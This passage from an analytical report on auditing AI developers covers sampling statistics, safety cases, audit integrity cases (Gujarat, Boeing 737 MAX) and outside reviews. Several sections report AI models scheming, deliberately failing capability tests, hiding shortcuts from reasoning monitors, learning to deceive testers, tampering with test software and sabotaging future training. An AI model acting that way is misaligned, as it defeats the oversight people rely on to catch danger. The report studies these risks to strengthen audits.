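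After n clean checks, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. With 25 clean checks, it is about 11 per cent.

One exception makes the same conclusion more expensive. The auditor now has to allow for two ways of getting such a good result by luck, which are finding no exceptions and finding exactly one. The sample must be large enough that

0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

and the smallest n that satisfies this is 93.

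| Versions checked | Exceptions found | Upper bound on the share that broke the rule (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 59 | 1 | 8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% |
| 124 | 2 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

The audit plan should set the stopping point in advance. If an auditor starts with 59 versions and, on finding one exception, checks 34 more and uses the row for 93, the company gets a second chance to pass. If exactly 5 per cent of versions broke the rule, the company would pass at the first attempt about 4.8 per cent of the time and at the second about 2.6 per cent, so the auditor's real confidence would be between 92 and 93 per cent. That loss of confidence is small, but it would be much larger if the auditor kept extending the sample until the result looked acceptable.

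The figures also depend on random selection by the auditor. If the product team chooses which 59 versions to show, no bound follows.

An auditor should explain each exception as well as count it. If the auditor learns that a script opens access every night without waiting for the tests to finish, the estimated average across all versions no longer matters much, and the auditor should check every version the script handled.

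### When 5 per cent is too many

The table's figures are for a long list. For a register of exactly 400 versions, 59 clean checks leave room for up to 18 that broke the rule. That might be tolerable for a rule about expense claims, but it is little reassurance if a single untested version could help an employee attack a power grid, or could attack something itself while working unsupervised. If only one of the 400 broke the rule, a sample of 59 would miss it about 85 per cent of the time.

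Continuous auditing avoids the problem for checks that software can do, because the software can compare the fingerprints and times for all 400 versions. For checks that need a person, the auditors can examine every version from the largest training runs and sample the rest.

Engineers have the same difficulty when they test critical software. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, notes that testing can show that the rate of unsafe failures is below some bound, but that the bound is too high for systems such as aircraft electronics. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, report that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate a rate of about one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. The target for the most critical software in civil aircraft is one failure in a billion flying hours, and by one estimate they cite, demonstrating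 it would take 114,155 years of testing.

Bishop argues that engineers can still justify a stronger safety claim if something outside the software would prevent an accident, and if they correct faults as failures reveal them. An AI developer could similarly base part of its safety claim on limits to what a model can access. Many software standards instead required evidence about the development process, with stricter procedures for more critical software.

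### Whether the rule reduces the danger

Full compliance with the testing rule improves safety only if the tests detect dangerous versions and managers act on the results. Suppose staff test 95 per cent of versions, the tests detect 80 per cent of the dangerous ones they cover, and managers hold back 90 per cent of those detected. The control then stops about 68 per cent of dangerous versions (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90).

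Testing every version would raise this to 72 per cent. Tests that detected 95 per cent of dangerous versions would raise it to 81 per cent, even with one version in 20 still untested. These numbers are invented and assume that dangerous versions are no more likely than others to go untested. Still, they show how an audit could spend most of its effort on the part of the control where improvement would help least.

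Auditors can estimate how well the tests work by having specialists train a model to have a dangerous ability, then mixing it with ordinary versions so that the testers don't know which is which. If the testers miss the ability, their finding nothing in a real version is poor evidence that it is safe. Finding the planted ability is less conclusive about the tests, because a deliberately trained ability may be easier to detect than one that emerged by accident.

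To learn whether managers act on results, the auditors can look for documented cases in which the company's safety framework stopped or changed a decision. This check also comes from Gomez and colleagues' list. A company with no such case in two years may have built no dangerous model, or it may routinely find reasons to carry on. Reading what happened to the ten highest-scoring versions would help the auditors tell which explanation is right.

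### A good process and an unsafe product

The main objection to process-based assurance is that people can follow a careful process and still build something dangerous. Software engineers have argued about this for decades.

According to Habli and colleagues, McDermid (2001) found in *Software Safety* that the evidence did not support the assumption that more demanding levels in software standards correspond to lower risk, though McDermid acknowledged that this assessment was not conclusive. Even DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, included a warning to engineers not to infer a failure rate from a software level. Compliance could give engineers confidence in the software, but nobody had shown how the degree of confidence related to the number of failures.

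Good data on this are hard to get. *Software Safety Arguments* gives several reasons, including that investigators struggle to detect software failures in accidents and that companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive. Without such data, a developer cannot infer a level of safety from compliance, although the lack of data doesn't show that demanding procedures are useless.

The argument continued in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (February 2025), an exchange on a system-safety mailing list. One participant described the link between process and reliable code as a belief. Another recalled hearing that only two bugs had later turned up in Tokeneer, an access-control program of about 10,000 lines whose makers had tried to write it without any. That is an impressive result for a small program with a precise specification, but AI developers can learn little from the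 example because a frontier model has no such specification.

Michael Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999) makes a broader criticism of auditing. Power argues that political demands for accountability drove the growth of audits, and that people came to expect more of them than they could deliver. Organisations increasingly formalised their work so that auditors could check it, and Power argues that this often had harmful side effects on the work.

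One such effect is that attention shifts towards whatever is easy to check. A summary of Power's research, prepared for REF, the UK's assessment of university research, links the demand for auditable risk management to "box-ticking" and says that easily audited risks received more attention than difficult ones. An AI developer could easily make this mistake, because it can count finished tests in an afternoon, while judging whether a model hid an ability from its testers may take months and end without an answer.

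*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) revisits critics' complaints that Power's book *The Audit Society* concentrated on the UK, picked cases where auditing had already turned into ritual, and never explained how this happens. The critics have a fair point about the evidence, because cases picked this way can show that auditing sometimes turns into ritual, but not how often.

People often cite the 2017 Equifax breach as an example of controls that existed only on paper. According to a 2018 US House committee report, Equifax's policy was to patch critical flaws within 48 hours. In March 2017, its security staff told more than 400 employees to patch a newly announced flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used piece of web software. Nobody patched the website where consumers disputed their credit records, and a scan failed to find the flaw there. Attackers exploited the flaw in May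 and went unnoticed for 76 days, partly because an expired security certificate had disabled the equipment that inspected the site's traffic.

The Equifax case is weaker evidence against process-based assurance than it may seem, because Equifax's staff did not follow the process. Testing whether a control operates can catch this kind of failure, and in 2015 an internal audit found that Equifax was slow to patch and had no complete inventory of its systems. A developer with gaps in its register of models has a similar problem. Many of the problems at Equifax remained two years later. The case shows the danger of accepting a policy as proof that staff follow it, and of failing to fix what an audit finds. McDermid's argument is a more serious objection for a developer whose staff do everything the rules require.

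### What process evidence can support

Habli and colleagues accept much of McDermid's argument. They want the case for a system's safety to rest on evidence about the product, but they point out that people can produce that evidence badly. A process argument should therefore explain why a reader can trust each test result.

The worked example is weapons software that must not cause a premature launch. Black-box tests support the claim that a component meets its safety requirements. The process argument behind those tests covers whether the testers were competent and independent of the designers, whether the test cases covered every safety requirement, and whether the team ran them on the final code and the intended hardware. Mathematical proofs need similar support, because an engineer can write a correct proof about a model that does not match the real software.

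Used this way, process evidence has a limited role that is much easier to defend. In the dosage case, matching fingerprints would have shown that the medical test applied to that assistant, but not that the assistant's advice was safe. Habli and colleagues add that a process needs to be only as rigorous as the argument's reliance on its results requires. If a developer relies on a single test to rule out help with biological weapons, it should check that test far more closely than a test that only adds detail to a report.

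Process evidence also covers some risks that no test yet measures. If a model has an ability that nobody has thought to test for, clean test results won't reveal it. Records of who could use the model, how quickly staff investigated odd behaviour and whether they could shut off access are still relevant, because those controls limit the harm whatever its source. Process records are also relevant to failures in how the company trains its models, such as Google's misplaced penalty, which staff traced through their own records. An auditor can conclude from this evidence that the company would probably notice and respond to a surprise, but not how likely the surprise is or whether the response would come in time.

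### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Developers can also pay to have their process certified. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people, conduct internal audits, have top management review the results and correct what goes wrong. It must also compare its controls with a list in the standard and justify any omissions. A certificate means an outside body examined the management system and found that it met the requirements.

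The certificate does not cover the safety of any model. The standard sets no maximum error rate and no limit on dangerous abilities, so a developer could qualify with a fairly weak test for cyberattack skills if it had assessed the risk, recorded its choice and reviewed it on schedule. The certification body also examines only a sample of the company's work, so it can miss cases where the company did not meet the standard.

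Anyone who relies on a certificate should read its scope. A certificate for a customer-service product may not cover the research teams. If so, it gives no assurance that the company tested every version before staff used it. Gomez and colleagues say ISO and other security certificates strengthen confidence in particular technical claims, but they found little evidence that developers have any assurance over their governance as a whole or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

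A certificate is still some evidence that a company has a functioning way to manage AI risk, though someone has to connect that claim to a particular system. A company without version records would find it harder to get certified, and the yearly visits give staff a reason to keep their records up to date.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form of safety case, in which a claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts, and an argument explains why those facts justify the claim.

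Here is part of a safety case for the claim that staff can use version 212 of a model for programming without a serious risk that it will carry out a cyberattack. The details are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Type | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot break into a well-defended network | It failed all 40 practice attacks | Product | It failed on purpose |
| The tests gave it a fair chance | It had the same tools, and as many attempts, as staff can give it | Process | Staff have since connected a new tool |
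| The testers ran the version that staff use | The fingerprints match | Process | An engineer has since retrained the model |
| Monitoring would catch an attack | It caught 18 of 20 staged attacks | Product | Real attacks would look different |
| Someone would cut off access in time | Staff did so within ten minutes in four drills | Process | Nobody is on duty at weekends |

The 40 failures mean little without the process evidence about tools and versions, which is useful only when it supports a test result. The last column lists reasons for doubt that an auditor can investigate. Safety engineers call these "defeaters", and a finished safety case should answer each one or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

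Lee and colleagues explain why this method suits AI less well than reactors. Engineers design a reactor to a specification and can list most of the ways it might fail, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. Developers often have no agreed right answer to compare an output with, and may have to argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. A supplier may also change a model without telling the companies that build on it. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to keep updating a safety case as new test results and monitoring data come in.

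Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of what the method involves. They write that in aerospace, a system is safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They argue that most work on AI safety cases focuses on testing a finished model for dangers and gives little attention to decisions about training data, which could have removed those dangers earlier. They warn that a safety case that leaves out this history can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms what the company already wanted to do.

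Their criticism applies well to process-based assurance, and they sketch an alternative that includes evidence from development, release and later use. It covers two dangers: deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. Nobody has yet shown that a safety case of this kind leads to better decisions about a real frontier model.

### A test of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave outsiders an unusual chance to examine one. It concerned "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both great skill at stealth and some awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and that tests showed Gemini lacked both.

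For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing the safety case. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and releasing its tests, then tried to find flaws in the argument.

Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked essentially the same thing, whether the model noticed that it had to change a settings file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model could also fail a test because it was bad at using tools, or because it understood the situation and chose not to act. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not reliably show these behaviours in the tests, but gave only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

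They also challenged the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent mistaken orders for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases ordinary controls failed on a powerful system, without anyone hiding anything. These accidents are a good answer to the safety case's headline claim, which covered severe harm from a misaligned model in general. They are less telling against the narrower argument about scheming, since a scheming model has to get past people who may be looking for it.

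The most relevant criticism for an auditor is that the safety case relied on product evidence alone. It included no assurance that results for one version would still apply after an update, that the model could not tamper with the testing software, or that the company would keep up its oversight under commercial pressure. The reviewers argue that any one of these gaps is enough to undermine confidence in a release. Their point that good test results guarantee little without a sound process complements McDermid's objection that a good process does not guarantee a good product.

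The review is limited because the reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or published it as research. They judged the safety case by the standards for a release decision, which is harsh if it was only an experiment. Some of the missing process evidence may exist inside the company, and an internal auditor with access to the change logs could check fairly quickly.

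### Whether anyone understands the argument

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safety case is becoming weaker evidence that the people who produced it understand the system. A good safety case used to be hard to write without that understanding. But companies make decisions under time pressure, and AI tools can write a coherent document that nobody at the company has thought through. An auditor who checks only that the safety case exists and is consistent would not notice this.

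Under one proposal, the person who makes the decision writes a short statement of their own understanding, with supporting evidence. That person should be able to explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they do not understand and state whether it matters. The wider method involves judging which simplifications in the argument are "true enough" for the decision, since every test simplifies real use.

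The evidence for the proposal is thin so far. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worked through a hypothetical case in which a robot maker wants an AI agent to write some of its code. They found that the method exposed gaps and led them to improve the system's design, but they did not try the tests of understanding on any real decision-maker. An executive could also rehearse the answers to these tests.

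Even so, an auditor could borrow the idea without adopting the whole method. Before version 212 goes to staff, the auditor could ask the person who approves it which change would make the test results invalid, and what result would have made them refuse. The vice-president in the dosage case approved a launch based on the words "medical safety: pass". If an auditor had asked which languages the test covered, the vice-president would have had to find out.

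## Protecting the honesty of the audit

Audits depend on human judgement, so people have reason to doubt them. Raji and colleagues respond with procedural justice, the idea that people accept a result as legitimate because a fair and thorough process led to it. They argue that an audit is credible when the auditors follow an established procedure and a code of conduct. They cite international surveys of tax compliance, which found that a fixed and vetted audit method was one of the most effective ways to persuade companies to respect the results and pay in full. In finance, companies tended to dismiss audit results when they sensed dishonesty or secrecy in the auditor's methods.

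This evidence is about whether the audited company accepts the result, but a company can accept a wrong result, since a product team has little reason to dispute a lenient audit. Audit integrity is a stricter requirement because the findings have to follow from the evidence and a fixed procedure, not from the interests of the people involved.

Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share the company's interests and that an audit can become an act of "reputation management". They mainly advise auditors to be mindful of their own and the company's biases, which offers little protection to an auditor whose finding could delay a launch and cost colleagues their bonuses. They add that in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, internal audit is only one part of a larger system of required checks, so they don't claim that procedure is enough by itself. A researcher could test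 how much procedure achieves by keeping it the same and changing what the auditors stand to gain or lose, and an experiment in India came close to doing this.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories likely to pollute heavily. On paper, the system was strict. Auditors worked in teams of four with set qualifications, visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and reported in a standard format. The regulator recertified the teams every two years and could decertify them for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

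The plant, however, chose and paid its auditor. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors who charged the lower price were probably not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants. The researchers picked about half the plants at random for a reformed system and left the rest as they were. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the reformed system, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements on unannounced visits, typically about ten days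 after the audit. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy, with the more accurate half of the auditors receiving 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the ordinary plants, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of the ordinary plants as within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59 per cent were over it in the repeat measurements.

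| Share of readings | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particles just under the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particles just under the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Auditors in both systems had the same qualifications, measuring methods and report format. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two systems and found that its auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed plant. So the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest firms. A fixed procedure and the threat of being struck off had not kept auditors honest while the plants could choose and pay them.

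The reformed plants also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the ordinary group about six months after the last audits. The improvement was mainly in waste water, with no clear change in air pollution. The cuts came mostly from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for the dirtiest plants, so they had the most to lose from an accurate report. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

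Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but this comparison over time is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. If nobody repeated the measurements, a plant could offer the auditor a bribe larger than even a generous fee. Repeat measurements would be less effective if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still get work.

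### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

The Gujarat auditors came from outside the plants they checked, but insiders can also check for an outside body. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer's employees carry out many of the checks that an aircraft meets FAA rules. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role as "authorized representatives". They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

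The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) examines how this arrangement worked for an aircraft that crashed twice, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down, was central to both crashes. In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approving the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

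The committee's staff found four issues that representatives knew about but the FAA did not. The most serious was a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Several representatives knew of the test, but none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it. In 2016 another representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, decided that no requirement had been broken and made minor adjustments, but the concern never reached the FAA.

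The other two cases were less dramatic. In one, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS new might mean more certification work and pilot training, after which a representative approved a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing's lawyers later told the committee that the team had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but the same record limited that name to internal use. In the other case, a representative knew that a cockpit alert did not work on most of the fleet. The alert was not critical to safety, but the approved design required it.

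Some of the representatives did raise concerns inside Boeing, but colleagues explained them away. They struggled partly because they lacked direct access to the FAA. People in this role had previously dealt regularly with a contact there, but a new arrangement put Boeing managers in between, partly to reduce the number of questions that reached the FAA's specialists.

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. More than 520 took part. Thirty-nine per cent said they had experienced what they saw as undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. Twenty-nine per cent of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting it. When members of Congress asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the survey, he pointed out that 97 per cent understood how to report undue pressure.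 Both figures can be true, because representatives can know how to report pressure and still worry about what will happen if they do.

The survey records perceptions and does not show that anyone approved something unsafe because of pressure. It also has no comparison group, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Boeing's chief engineer told Congress that the company trained its managers on undue pressure and that the FAA had audited and accepted its follow-up. But after that audit, the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020). The Democratic majority's staff wrote the committee's report, but much of it relies on Boeing's emails and documents, and an international panel of aviation authorities also found signs of undue pressure.

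### How people bend an audit

Nobody in these four cases needed to forge a test result, and most ways to distort an audit don't require forgery either. Suppose the developer in the dosage case now has an internal audit team examining the medical test before the next launch.

Suppose the head of product proposes that the auditors look only at English, because support for Tagalog is "experimental". This could be a sensible way to save time, or a way to avoid the one result that would stop the launch. A scope is suspect if it shrinks after the audit begins or leaves out something the company itself rated high-risk. The board should approve the scope and a list of what it omits, and the auditors should tell the board about any later change.

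Managers seldom refuse outright to hand over a record. They are more likely to send a summary of the test log, or to send the full log two days before the report is due. If the auditors write down when they asked for each record and when it came, a team that takes five weeks when others take three days will stand out. Direct access to the logs is better, because the auditors then don't have to ask. But neither measure would uncover a fact that the auditors don't know to ask about, such as the ten-second test at Boeing. Staff therefore need a written duty to tell the auditors anything they know that could change a finding, even if no rule mentions it.

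Softening is harder to spot because everything in the final report may be true. The auditors' draft might read, "The test did not cover Tagalog, and 6 of 50 Tagalog answers gave a dangerous dose." After two rounds of comments, the report might read, "There are opportunities to broaden language coverage." The product team must be able to comment on drafts, since auditors make mistakes. The auditors can keep every draft and log who asked for each change, what evidence they offered and whether the change corrected a fact or lowered the severity. If the team still disagrees, the auditors can print its objection beside the finding so the board can read both.

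A log is little help to an auditor who depends on the person asking for the change. Schuett lists capture by senior management among the main limitations of internal audit and cites five studies of how hard it is for internal auditors to become or remain independent. The board's audit committee should therefore appoint the head of audit, set their pay and approve any dismissal, after hearing from them without management present. None of that pay should depend on launches or the share price. Even so, a chief executive can refuse the team new staff or privately tell the directors that the head of audit is difficult. The directors should ask each year whether anyone has cut the team's budget or turned down its requests, and why.

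Auditors may also end up checking their own work. Few people understand medical tests of AI models, so the company may hire an auditor from the team that wrote the test. Comparing each auditor's past jobs with the areas they now audit will reveal the conflict. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period of, say, a year, during which the former tester can explain the test to the auditors but not judge it. An auditor who hopes to join the product team next year has a similar conflict, so the period should apply in both directions. This is hard for a team of three, which may have to exclude the only person who knows the subject.

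Management can also accept a finding and do nothing about it. The signs are a deadline that is repeatedly extended, a problem that recurs in the next audit, or a fix that the responsible engineer marked complete without a new test. Equifax's auditors had reported its slow patching two years before the breach. If a fix has not passed a repeat of the failed test by its deadline, the matter should go to the board. The board can grant more time or accept the risk, but it should have to record its decision.

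A warning can reach the board and still get no answer. Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at a Boeing factory, warned the company in 2018 that exhausted staff and a rushed schedule were endangering safety. On 19 February 2019, Pierson wrote to every member of Boeing's board and received no reply. The second 737 MAX crash came less than three weeks later. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the factory's problems contributed to either crash. A reply might therefore have changed nothing, but the directors did not know that when they left the letter unanswered.

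A protected channel for staff has to address two reasons for silence. Boeing's representatives feared the consequences of reporting concerns. In an FAA survey in 2019 and 2020, which only a quarter of staff answered, 49 per cent of respondents said they did not report safety concerns because they thought nobody would act on them. To reduce fear, the channel must bypass the employee's manager, and the auditors should check a year later whether people who used it have lost pay, promotions or their jobs. Because some staff expect to be ignored, every report also needs a reply by a set date, including reports that turn out to be wrong.

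Finally, a company can use the audit as advertising. It announces that auditors have reviewed its new assistant, and readers assume the review covered everything. If the company publishes only the audits that went well, it will mislead readers even if every report is accurate. It should decide before each audit what it will publish, and include at least the scope, the criteria, what the auditors could not see and the number of serious findings. Details that would help an attacker can stay confidential as long as the company says in the published version that it left something out.

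### Checking the checkers

The Gujarat experiment also suggests repeating a random sample of the auditors' tests, a safeguard that AI companies could copy fairly directly. If an auditor misreports k results and a second team repeats a random 20 per cent of all tests, the chance of catching at least one false report is about 1 − 0.8^k, assuming that repeating a misreported test would expose it. That chance is only 20 per cent for one false result, but 67 per cent for five and 89 per cent for ten.

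Repeating a test on an AI model is easier in one respect than repeating a measurement of factory smoke, which changes from day to day, because a saved model with a matching fingerprint is the same model a month later. Its answers may still vary from run to run, so the second team should look for differences larger than chance would explain. Someone other than the head of audit should choose which results the team repeats, and the auditors should not know the choice in advance.

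Having a second team repeat the tests exposes false results but not missing ones. If the head of product has already persuaded everyone to leave out Tagalog, the second team can repeat the whole English test and find the original results accurate. The method is also less useful for judgements on which two honest auditors may disagree, such as whether a safety case is convincing.

### The safety-washing objection

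Some critics think no internal safeguards can make a company's audit of itself credible. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", meaning it makes a company look safe without making it safer. They compare it with accounting, where nobody would accept a business that refused an outside audit because it had checked its own books. Nor would anyone accept a business that wrote its own accounting standards, which is roughly what a developer does when it audits itself against its own safety framework.

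The most useful criticism from Manheim and colleagues is that an audit stops acting as a check if a team can keep adjusting the model and rerunning the audit until it passes. The audit becomes a development tool, and the final report describes a model with no known problems. Fine-tuning may have hidden the problem without removing it, and outsiders never learn that the company's process produced a dangerous model. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report a serious failure even if the company fixed it before release, much as financial auditors report a material misstatement as well as having it corrected.

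This seems right, but it is not an argument against auditing during development itself, because the main reason to audit early is to find faults while engineers can still fix them. An internal team can do that and still keep the original failure on record, with the date and the fix. Manheim and colleagues add that auditors should expect to find safety failures that the company had already caught and recorded, and should treat the absence of any as a warning sign. If there are none, the developer has probably stopped recording them.

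They also warn that repeatedly testing a model against simple audits could teach it to deceive its testers. Something similar happened by accident in the Google training run that Dragan and Popa described, where a misplaced penalty on the model's written reasoning led it to mention its shortcuts less often. Auditors should therefore keep some of their tests secret from the people who train the model. After the engineers fix a failure, the auditors can check for the same weakness with questions the engineers have never seen.

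Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board, an independent body that would write and keep revising the rules for how auditors work. Developers, regulators and the people AI affects would all take part. Accounting already has such boards. Manheim and colleagues want one for AI partly because fixed standards for AI go out of date within a year or so. They point out that ChatGPT went through several underlying models and gained the ability to handle images in less than a year, and an audit designed for the first version would have missed much of what later versions could do.

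That creates some tension with Raji and colleagues, who want a fixed procedure because people trust it. Both demands can be met if the procedure stays fixed during an audit and changes only between audits. The developer should not control the changes, because it could then rewrite the test after each bad result. A standards board would be a natural body to make them. Without one, the company's board could approve each revision and publish the reasons.

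The proposal also has weaknesses. Manheim and colleagues argue mainly by analogy with other industries and offer little direct evidence of how often internal AI audits become safety-washing. Aviation is one of their models of a good safety culture, but one of the most developed certification systems in the world approved the flawed 737 MAX. According to the House committee's staff, FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, so industry can capture an outside body too. A standards board would also need technical knowledge concentrated in the companies it sets rules for. Manheim and colleagues want the industry to participate actively but warn that industry-led standards lack credibility, and much would depend on who held a majority of the board's votes.

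One of their suggestions, which needs no new institution, is to publish any confidentiality agreements that outside evaluators sign to work inside a company. They accept that such agreements may be necessary. If the terms were public, readers could tell whether an evaluator who mentions no danger found none or wasn't allowed to mention it. An auditor negotiating alone can't easily insist on this, because the developer could choose someone else.

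### What carries over to AI companies

Some of these safeguards have better evidence than others. A randomised experiment in Gujarat supports taking the auditor's selection and pay away from the audited party, repeating some of the tests and rewarding accuracy. It tested these measures in combination, on outside firms that measured pollution. It also gives some reason to doubt that rotation is enough, because the ordinary system already required rotation after three years and 29 per cent of its readings were still falsely reported as within the pollution limit.

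The argument for a direct channel and a duty to volunteer information rests largely on the Boeing case. It is a single case with no comparison, but it closely resembles the situation of an AI company's internal auditors, who are also employees checking a complex product while colleagues wait to release it. The support for cooling-off periods, logs of drafts and publication is mostly common sense and professional custom. Keeping a log of drafts takes so little effort that a company hardly needs an experiment to justify it, but better evidence on cooling-off periods would be useful because a small team can lose its best expert to one.

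Conditions in Gujarat were also favourable in ways that AI companies can't count on. The law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, and a second visit could establish roughly what the true level was. Many dangers from AI have no agreed limit and no conclusive test. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, enough to assign them at random, while few people anywhere can audit a frontier model. The regulator also used its powers, and about 10 per cent of the plants had their electricity or water cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. If honest reports had led to nothing, the plants would have had little reason to pollute less. An AI developer similarly has little reason to change its practices if its board ignores the auditors.

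Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, but in their footnotes they cite a study of insiders that supports a similar conclusion. At one credit rating agency, an internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side. This suggests that employees can be fairly honest about their own company's work when they are kept away from its customers and sales.

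For an AI company, the nearest equivalent of the central fund is a budget that the board controls and the product teams cannot touch. The board can also hire outsiders to repeat a fifth of the tests. This copies the Gujarat reform imperfectly, because the directors belong to the company too and may own shares in it. An auditor appointed by the board is independent of the head of product, but the company is still choosing and paying its own auditor, as the plants did under the ordinary system. Changing reporting lines inside the company cannot solve this problem, but someone outside the company could choose and pay the people who repeat the tests.

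## Having outsiders verify the internal audit

An outsider who doubts an internal audit can check it without repeating all of it. If the internal auditors kept their files, the outsider can re-run some of the tests, go back to the original logs for a sample of cases, question staff, or look for gaps in the argument.

Each method catches a different kind of error. In the dosage case, re-running the medical test could expose a false result but not the missing languages. Someone reading the argument "no dangerous answers in 2,000 questions, so the advice is safe" would probably ask which languages the questions covered. But they would have to assume that the stated facts are true. If the testers had run an older model, the argument would look just as good, and the mistake would show only in the logs.

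Interviews help with facts that nobody wrote down, particularly if the outsider asks engineers what happened before they learn what their managers said.

### METR's review of a sabotage report

The best-documented attempt to have outsiders verify a frontier developer's internal audit took about ten weeks in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) examined the risk that Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of future models. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own employees and one by the non-profit METR.

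According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR a draft of the employees' review and the full report, including the passages it planned to keep from the public. METR also saw sample data from tests of the models' behaviour and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold.

METR could therefore tell the public whether the deletions hid anything important, which ordinary readers could not check. It found the deletions small, clearly marked and justified. Only two affected its own judgement: an estimate of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, the public version says that Anthropic had shared this information.

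METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment depended on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning, something Google had done by accident.

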